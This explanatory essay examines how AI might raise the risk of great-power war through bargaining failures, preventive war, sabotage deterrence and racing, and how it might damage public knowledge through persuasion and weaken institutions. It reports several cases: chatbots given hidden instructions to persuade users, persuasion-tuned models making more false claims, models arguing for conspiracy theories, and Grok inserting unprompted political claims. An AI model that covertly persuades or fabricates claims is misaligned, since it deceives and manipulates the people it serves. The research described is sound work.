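A model's advice can worsen an existing crisis, but AI might also cause crises by changing governments' expectations of how strong their countries will be in a few years. A government that thinks its rival's AI will soon make resistance hopeless may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Ord guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk, so even a modest increase in the chance of such a war could matter.

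### War as failed bargaining

War is expensive, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, illustrates this with two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If war is costly, the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling, such a deal always exists. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show why they failed to reach a deal.

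One reason is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to exaggerate both. If each player in the example expects to win 75% of the time, each thinks the fight is worth $55, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak country would also claim to be strong.

AI could make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can count tanks and help estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms are running inside. If a country's AI found a way into a rival's computers, the country could prove it by breaking in, but the rival would then repair the flaw. Spies inside the leading AI projects might therefore make war less likely.

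The other main reason is that governments can't always make credible promises. No world police force will punish a government that breaks its word, so a deal may fail if one side will later have good reason to break it. This can happen when striking first gives a large advantage. If whoever attacked first won the $100 fight 80% of the time, a surprise attack would be worth $60 to either player, and a peaceful split of $100 could not give them both that much. AI might increase this advantage by improving cyberattacks or exposing a rival's second-strike forces. However, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Europe's leaders believed in 1914 that striking first mattered a great deal, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July.

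Fearon thinks preventive war is more common. A country that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival may attack before the balance shifts. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war".

### How large a shift makes war rational

Suppose two countries both claim a territory that will produce $10 billion a year for ten years. They are equally strong now, but one of them, the rising country, will be stronger next year. A war would cost each side $20 billion, and the winner would keep all the income from then on.

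If the declining country fights now, it can expect $30 billion, which is half of $100 billion minus the war's $20 billion cost. If it waits and its chance of winning falls to 30%, a war next year would be worth only $7 billion to it, which is 30% of the remaining $90 billion minus the same cost. The rising country would then have no reason to offer it more than about $7 billion. Even if the rising country also gave up all $10 billion of this year's income to keep the peace, the declining country would end up with only $17 billion, which is less than it can expect from fighting now.

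| Declining country's chance of winning next year | Most it can expect from peace | What it can expect from war now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| 45% | $30.5 billion | $30 billion |
| 40% | $26 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | $17 billion | $30 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $30 billion |

War becomes rational for the declining country if its chance of winning will fall from 50% to below about 44%. Both countries would still prefer to share the income equally for ten years, which would give each of them $50 billion. The rising country would be willing to promise this today, but it could demand more next year.

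Neither country has misjudged the other. As Fearon emphasises, the declining country fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Greater openness about AI would therefore reduce the risk of war from miscalculation but wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse by showing a government how quickly it was falling behind.

Fearon's own model has no end date. In that model, the declining country attacks if

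δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising country's chance of winning now and p₂ is its chance after the shift. The declining country's cost of war, c, is measured in years of income from whatever is in dispute, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. If the countries start equal, war costs two years' income, and δ is 0.9, then war is rational once the rising country's future chance of winning exceeds 58%. That is a shift of about eight percentage points, close to the result in the simpler example.

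In the ten-year example, the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining country's chance of winning fell from 50% to 30% at five points a year, the rising country could always pay it enough to make waiting worthwhile. A binding promise by the rising country to divide future income in proportion to strength would also help, because the declining country would then attack only if its chance of winning was about to fall below 22%. If war cost each side more than $40 billion, no shift would make it rational, because the rising country could offer more than war was worth just by giving up the first year's income.

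### What if the first to build superintelligence wins everything?

Some strategists expect the first country with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The LessWrong essay puts the chance of this above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. The shift in power would be sudden and enormous. The winner could also break any earlier promise, because the rest of the world combined would be too weak to punish it.

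This expectation also makes the destructiveness of war a weaker deterrent. A government would not risk its cities for ten years' income from a territory, but it might if it thought the alternative was permanent subjugation. Because this decision depends on what governments believe, a country might start a war to stop a project that would have failed anyway.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems. Superintelligence may look like such a prize because only one country can be first. But a country might accept coming second if it could be sure that the winner would leave it alone and share the wealth. The essay suggests that better lie detectors could provide this assurance by showing whether leaders meant to keep their promises. Alternatively, developers could build a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own government overpower others.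 Both ideas depend on a rival trusting technology that it may not be able to inspect.

Fearon describes an older solution, in which a rising country gives up some of the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals in this way. The equivalent for AI might be to give a rival access to the best models or to computing power. That would be hard to defend at home, especially for a government that thought its lead would soon be decisive.

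### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang propose that the great powers deter one another from seeking such an advantage by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

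Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in a standoff in which each could sabotage the others' AI projects, whether or not they have a policy about it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons: data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The proposal is meant to make sabotage more predictable. Governments would discuss in advance which activities they would not tolerate, agree on ways to inspect each other's projects, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that sabotage became impossible. The main activity to deter would be fully automated AI research, which could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

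If sabotage works, it prevents the shift in power that would motivate a preventive war, and does much less harm than a war would. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, the three argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might continue and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that increasingly severe attacks would lead it to expect worse. In doing so they concede part of the objection, since the threat now depends on harm beyond the loss of the project, and therefore on a greater risk of war.

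A government would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious threshold for an attack and that two countries might threaten war over ambiguous evidence. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

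Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, but no rival has shut down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while an automated research project might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

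They also point out that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their policy. But a policy of sabotage could add to the danger if it made governments quicker to attack on weak evidence.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes an earlier proposal that resembles MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, which signatories would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Both plans require governments to detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. But an attack under Yudkowsky's plan would enforce a treaty, while under MAIM a country could act on its own judgment that a rival had gone too far.

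### The case against racing

A government might instead try to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this would be a mistake even for a purely selfish country, including the likely winner. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive advantage, it matters greatly who gains that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be. They accept all four for much of their argument.

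They describe the choice as a game between two countries. Higher numbers are better, but only their order matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
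| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Supporters of racing see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is worth less to both sides because it would increase several dangers. Misaligned AI is one, but preventive war, misuse, the accumulation of smaller harms and a gradual loss of human control could all happen even if researchers solved alignment. A race leaves less time for legislation, diplomacy and safety research, and it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Many safety tests are useful only if a developer can stop when a model fails them, and a country that is racing may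 refuse to stop.

They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as it hoped. A country with AI 15 generations ahead of its rival's might dominate it, but a lead of one generation might make little difference. Rivals can steal the leader's models, copy them by studying their answers, or sabotage the project. An intelligence explosion could produce a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

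The last column of the table supports restraint less than it appears to. Racing is as good as refraining if the other country refrains, and better if the other country races, so a country that was at all unsure whether its rival would refrain would still race. The argument for restraint works only if cooperation has some extra benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, for example through joint safety research and shared rules. If this raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, refraining would be the better choice whenever the other side was more than 50% likely to refrain.

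Much therefore depends on whether rivals can reassure each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that the United States and China were not yet racing in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. That evidence is more than a year old. AI companies have since talked about automating their own research, which may have given governments more reason to hurry.

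Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider sabotage a possible temporary alternative to racing, but they are unsure whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Better cybersecurity could also block the milder forms of sabotage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that each side can check and enforce.

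### How smaller wars could draw in the great powers

The great powers could also be drawn into a war that starts elsewhere. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, question the usual assumption that smaller conflicts, including civil wars and proxy wars, matter much less for catastrophic risk than great-power war does. They ask whether the two could be within a factor of ten of each other in importance, and test three hypotheses about what smaller conflicts do as AI advances:

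- They make great-power war more likely.
- They increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
- They increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

Kempkey and colleagues use two models for great-power war. The first follows individual conflicts:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that diplomacy defuses)

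They present the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. But because the formula starts with the rate of smaller wars, the result is better read as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, 10% draw in great powers on opposite sides, 5% of those escalate towards direct fighting, and diplomacy defuses 95% of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is then 0.015 a year. If AI reduced diplomacy's success rate from 95% to 90%, that number would double. These figures are invented, but they show how a small decline in crisis management could greatly increase the risk.

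The second model covers wars that make the whole world more dangerous without escalating themselves:

risk = destabilising effect of smaller wars × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

A destabilising effect of 1 means that smaller wars do not change the risk, while 1.25 means they raise it by a quarter. In this model, many minor conflicts could add up to a serious danger even if none was likely to spread.

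The most direct route to great-power war is a proxy conflict. A violent clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea, for instance, could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have rival great powers as patrons, and at least six outside states support different sides in Sudan's civil war. AI could add to the danger if an autonomous weapon attacked a great power's forces by mistake, or if fake videos made it harder to negotiate during a crisis. But governments often use proxies to avoid fighting each other directly, and AI could also improve early warning.

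The Cold War is the strongest evidence against this route, because dozens of proxy conflicts never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it, sometimes only barely. The record is too short to rule out that the danger was high. Even if each of 40 proxy conflicts had an independent 2% chance of causing a superpower war, there would be a 45% chance that none did. Whether any proxy conflict led to a great-power war also depends on the definition of a great power, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea.

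Some of their evidence of danger is less relevant. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, but the count does not show that proxy wars caused them. A study of 58 cases in which great powers committed to defending an ally is a better guide. It found that the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41% of the time.

Smaller wars can also damage relations between great powers more gradually. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Armenia moved closer to the West after Russia, preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, failed to protect it from Azerbaijan. These new alliances are untested, which may tempt rivals to challenge them. Kempkey and colleagues think cheap drones could make it easier for countries to switch patrons, and that AI-generated disinformation could spread from local wars into great-power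 diplomacy. But realignment can create clearer spheres of influence, and tools that record where an image came from may help people identify fakes.

The third route is weapons testing in smaller wars. In Ukraine, an AI system called Avengers identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the war, and other countries have increased their spending on autonomous weapons. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. Drones in Ukraine have inflicted very heavy losses on large armoured attacks, and weapons that favour defenders can discourage attacks.

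Five variables recur in the analysis, and each affects both models.

| Variable | Effect on a particular conflict | Effect on relations between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | Disinformation makes it harder to negotiate a way out | Governments trust each other less |
| Time to decide | Autonomous systems leave less time for human judgement | Crises move faster than diplomats |
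| Perceived threats | Great powers intervene because they fear the outcome | Tension stays high between crises |
| Spread of AI capabilities | Well-armed local groups attract outside attention | Technology from war zones shifts the military balance |
| Weakening of norms | Governments intervene and use force more readily | Crises start and escalate more easily |

Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying these variables first, other things being equal, because improving one could reduce several dangers. But how often a variable appears doesn't show how much it matters, as with the arrows on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map. The spread of AI capabilities also drives several of the routes, so treating those routes as independent could count the same danger more than once.

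The model estimates harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts by their success rate and severity. People can learn practical skills in war zones that they can't get from a language model. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars probably increase the expected harm from terrorism, mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed. Their hypothesis about losing control of AI is the most speculative. An army under pressure might deploy unreliable systems, give them too much authority and be unable to inspect them properly, but it might also avoid unpredictable weapons because mistakes in war do so much damage.

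They decline to estimate the size of any of these effects. By "likely" they mean that a risk will probably rise, not that it will rise by much, and they warn that the increase from proxy wars may be small. They never estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so they can't say whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of that. They conclude only that the evidence does not justify assuming a large gap between the two.

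### Reasons to doubt that AI will cause a great-power war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think a country would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This may be because a country with a monopoly would expect to win with acceptable losses, whereas a country without AGI might already be too weak.

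The early nuclear age is the closest precedent. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not go to war to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. Neither superpower attacked China before its first nuclear test in 1964. Governments have used force against the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States has done more recently in Iran. These few cases suggest that sabotage or a limited strike is more likely than a full-scale war, and that governments are more cautious when the target is powerful.

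The shift in power may also be too slow to justify a war. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticizes deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, partly because American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. China's best models were still some months behind in late 2026. China is at a greater disadvantage in computing power because the United States restricts its access to the most advanced chips. But in Fearon's model, a steady disadvantage does not cause a preventive war, because the weaker side gains nothing by fighting sooner. The risk of preventive war would arise if automated research suddenly turned the American advantage in chips into a rapidly growing lead.

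It is also unclear how much China's leaders want AGI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers how far China is pursuing it rather than promoting less capable but useful AI. A government that expected AI to transform its factories, but not to determine which country dominates the world, would have little reason to go to war over a rival's AI development.

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest restraint on war between great powers. In the ten-year example, no shift in power could justify a war that cost each side more than $40 billion, because the territory was not worth it. The damage from a nuclear war would far outweigh almost anything either country could win. This restraint would weaken if a government feared that AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

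Governments can reduce that fear without deciding who should win the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. Their strategy includes making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. In terms of Fearon's model, a country that expects it can defend itself against a rival's AI stands to lose less power, so it has less reason to attack first.

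## Whether AI damages public knowledge and institutions

A country can defend itself against a rival's AI or a new disease only if its officials can find out what is happening and the public will act on what they say. Some researchers fear that AI makes both less likely. They argue that a society handles every other danger worse if its people can't agree on basic facts, or if its courts, legislatures and agencies can't turn agreement into action. AI would then be a risk factor for pandemics, wars and AI takeover.

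For AI to increase existential risk by damaging public knowledge and institutions, it has to change what people believe or how institutions work, the overall change has to be for the worse, and the damage has to make an existential catastrophe more likely. Researchers have done many experiments on whether AI changes beliefs, but they have much less evidence about the effects of those changes.

### Epistemic security

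*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes rather than particular beliefs, a society could be wrong about a new disease and still be epistemically secure if it had good ways of discovering the mistake.

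Seger and colleagues describe four problems. People who spread falsehoods, deliberately or by mistake, can interfere with public decisions more easily than in the past. There is too much information for anyone to follow, so publishers sacrifice accuracy to get attention. Communities that reject unwelcome information form quickly and persist. Technologies that select or produce information make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. AI is most directly involved in the last problem, through recommendation algorithms and software that generates text, but it can worsen all four.

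The team held workshops to study how these problems might combine in an emergency. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists the six invented scenarios: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state's fake news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each one, participants mapped who would try to resolve the crisis, who would try to make it worse, and where someone could intervene. Such exercises are good for finding weak points, but they can't show how often real crises would unfold this way, because the participants made up the events.

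Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to because of the risks they now face. Seger does not claim that public knowledge is in a particularly bad state or will get much worse, but a society could become unable to cope with these risks even if it got no worse at sharing information.

This argument is compatible with much progress. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* notes that reliable information has never been easier to provide, and that science has given people vaccines and a possible way to deflect asteroids. The difficulty is getting people to recognise good information and act on it.

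### How much a conversation can change

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion so far, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about nine points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

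An earlier, smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit from conversation. In that study, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger study also found little benefit from tailoring. Giving a model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points, much less than people who fear individually targeted propaganda might expect.

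Claims that sounded factual made a bigger difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models told to concentrate on information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Later training also mattered more than size. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

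The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. Accuracy tended to be lower when models were more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model instructed to make things up made more false claims without changing more minds. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones. People who talk to it may come away with false beliefs even if the opinion it argued for was reasonable.

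Voters are harder to move on a presidential candidate than on an unfamiliar policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. In Massachusetts, conversations about legalising psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than ten points.

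*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference lasted a month. It also reports that, across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all were instructed to stick to the facts.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that included 14,779 British adults. A change of opinion doesn't always lead to action, so the experiments asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

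The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most petition signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing came mainly from existing supporters. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers do not know whether AI would have as much influence over a decision such as whether to get vaccinated.

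### What happens in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters, who used it as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

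| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | About 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in how strongly users felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

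A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread, and a change of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The one-point change in support is also too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but by the end 40% had still seen no mention of it. Even among people who encountered the hidden arguments, the researchers estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion.

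Elections come up even less often than economics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

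The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because its chatbot had instructions to be subtle and no one had trained the underlying models to be persuasive. Velez and colleagues also think that planting biased material in the sources a chatbot searches might have a larger effect. But they deliberately picked an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more polarised one.

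Campaigns and foreign propagandists can use AI to produce more advertisements, articles and posts, but the volume of this material is a poor measure of its influence. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. AI could cut the cost of an advertisement by 90% without making it more convincing, and voters would have no more time to watch the extra advertisements.

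The same caution applies to covert campaigns. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook's algorithm in 2016 to gather large groups of like-minded people and gradually make them more receptive to disinformation. This shows that the agency could find an audience, but not how many people in that audience changed their beliefs or votes. Counting fake accounts can also understate the danger, since one forged document could do great harm if it reached a president during a nuclear crisis.

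### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

AI's ability to change minds with facts can also be useful. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory explained it to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against their particular version. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy emotional needs, so evidence would do little to change them.

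Later work supports the result. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the method still worked when researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, described the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Larger reductions in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling.

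Conspiracy theories are harder to counter during a crisis, because rumours spread before investigators have established much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could reduce belief in theories about Charlie Kirk's assassination and the first attempt on Donald Trump's life. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who discussed their theory with the AI believed it about seven points less than people who discussed something irrelevant. The conversation also reduced belief more than a list of facts did. In the Kirk experiment, it increased trust in the official explanation but did not reduce support for political violence, which was already low.

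A model can also argue for a conspiracy theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a theory to a model that argued either for or against it. The models could increase belief as well as reduce it. The researchers later told participants about the deception and had a model correct its false claims, steps a propagandist would not take.

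Whether AI improves or damages public knowledge depends on what its developers and users tell it to do, and on what people choose to discuss with it. Someone certain that a vaccine is dangerous may never ask a chatbot to argue the opposite. But people ask chatbots factual questions for many ordinary reasons, so the accuracy of the answers they usually get may matter more than rare attempts to manipulate them.

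### Whether fakes make people doubt the truth

AI could also damage public knowledge without convincing anyone of a falsehood. If people know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Suppose 5% of damaging recordings of politicians used to be fake and 40% are now. A viewer who cannot tell real from fake and believes every recording would once have been right 95% of the time, but would now be right only 60% of the time. A guilty politician's denial becomes more plausible, even though the evidence against them is as good as before. Viewers need a better way to tell which recordings are genuine. Urging them to be more sceptical would not solve the problem, because their extra doubt is already reasonable.

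Experiments on persuasion provide only indirect evidence about this. In Velez and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot secretly argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they trusted and used it about as much as other users did. Their suspicion was about one product, not recordings or news in general. Velez and colleagues cite other experiments in which a chatbot became less persuasive if people thought it was politically biased, and in which a short lesson about AI helped protect people from political persuasion. Suspicion can therefore be a useful defence, but it might also make people resist a chatbot that was correcting a dangerous rumour.

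To test for a liar's dividend, researchers would need to show participants some fakes and then measure how often they rejected genuine recordings and new fakes. If participants rejected more of both, they would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling genuine recordings from fakes.

### How AI could weaken institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI threatens the rule of law, universities and the free press. In their view, these institutions survive because they can adapt while people continue to accept their decisions as legitimate. That depends on relationships between people who have defined roles, answer to one another, and can take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done. They think AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people. Hendrix (2026),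 in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, describes them as claiming that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions, even if nobody misuses the systems.

The argument points to a loss that a measure of efficiency would miss. A judge writing an opinion has to find reasons that other people can examine, and may have second thoughts while doing so. Software could produce the same ruling faster, but without that process. Still, "incompatible" is a strong word for a technology with so many uses. Letting AI decide cases would replace judges' reasoning, but using it to search old cases would not.

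Other lawyers have contested the essay, and Andrew Perlman published a response in January 2026. According to a Jotwell review of both pieces, trust in public and private institutions has fallen in the polls "year after year". This decline began before chatbots existed, so it must have other causes, and low trust today is poor evidence of what AI has done. AI could still speed up the decline in at least three ways.

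AI could damage institutions if officials lose expertise by delegating their work to it. Junior staff usually learn to judge policies by drafting many of them. If AI does the drafting, an agency may get good documents while its new staff never learn to recognise bad ones. Suppose 5% of the agency's remaining experts leave each year and nobody with the same skill replaces them. After ten years it will have lost about 40% of its experts, and after twenty about 64%. Outsiders might not notice the loss until the AI made a serious mistake that nobody at the agency could detect.

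Several governments have already published documents without checking them properly. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes three official publications between May 2025 and April 2026 that relied partly on nonexistent research. Outside researchers found that reports by the European Union's cybersecurity agency contained AI-generated or otherwise incorrect references. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists reported problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. The third was a White House report on health.

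These cases show careless checking rather than a loss of skill, since the officials might easily have found the errors if they had looked. Other institutions were also still working. Researchers and reporters caught the mistakes, the European agency corrected some of its links, and South Africa's policy never took effect. But during an epidemic or a military crisis, a government might act on a document before outsiders had read it.

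Machine-written submissions could also overwhelm public processes. Many agencies invite comments on proposed rules. If an agency receives 2,000 comments and spends ten minutes on each, one official can read them all in about eight weeks. If AI increases the number to 200,000, the same official would need 16 years. The agency would then have to ignore most of the comments or use AI to summarise them, and either choice would give people less reason to believe that officials consider what they write.

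The agency could limit the damage by verifying identities and grouping similar comments, because a thousand copies of an argument deserve no more weight than one. AI can also help people who have useful things to say but find formal writing difficult. But officials have traditionally used signatures and letters to judge how many people care about an issue, and the petition experiments suggest that these counts are becoming less reliable. If a short conversation can persuade many existing supporters to sign, a government may see a surge in signatures even though few people have changed their minds.

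The third possibility is that power becomes concentrated in a few companies or governments. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could change a chatbot's instructions and influence millions of people. Users noticed Grok's behaviour because it was clumsy. A subtler attempt would be harder to detect, but the eight-week experiment suggests it would also change fewer minds. Outside auditors might still discover it by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

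Persuasive AI may also be too easy to build for a few companies to monopolise it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies from a small open model. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A better training method could still give a company an advantage, but it could also give one to an extremist group with modest resources.

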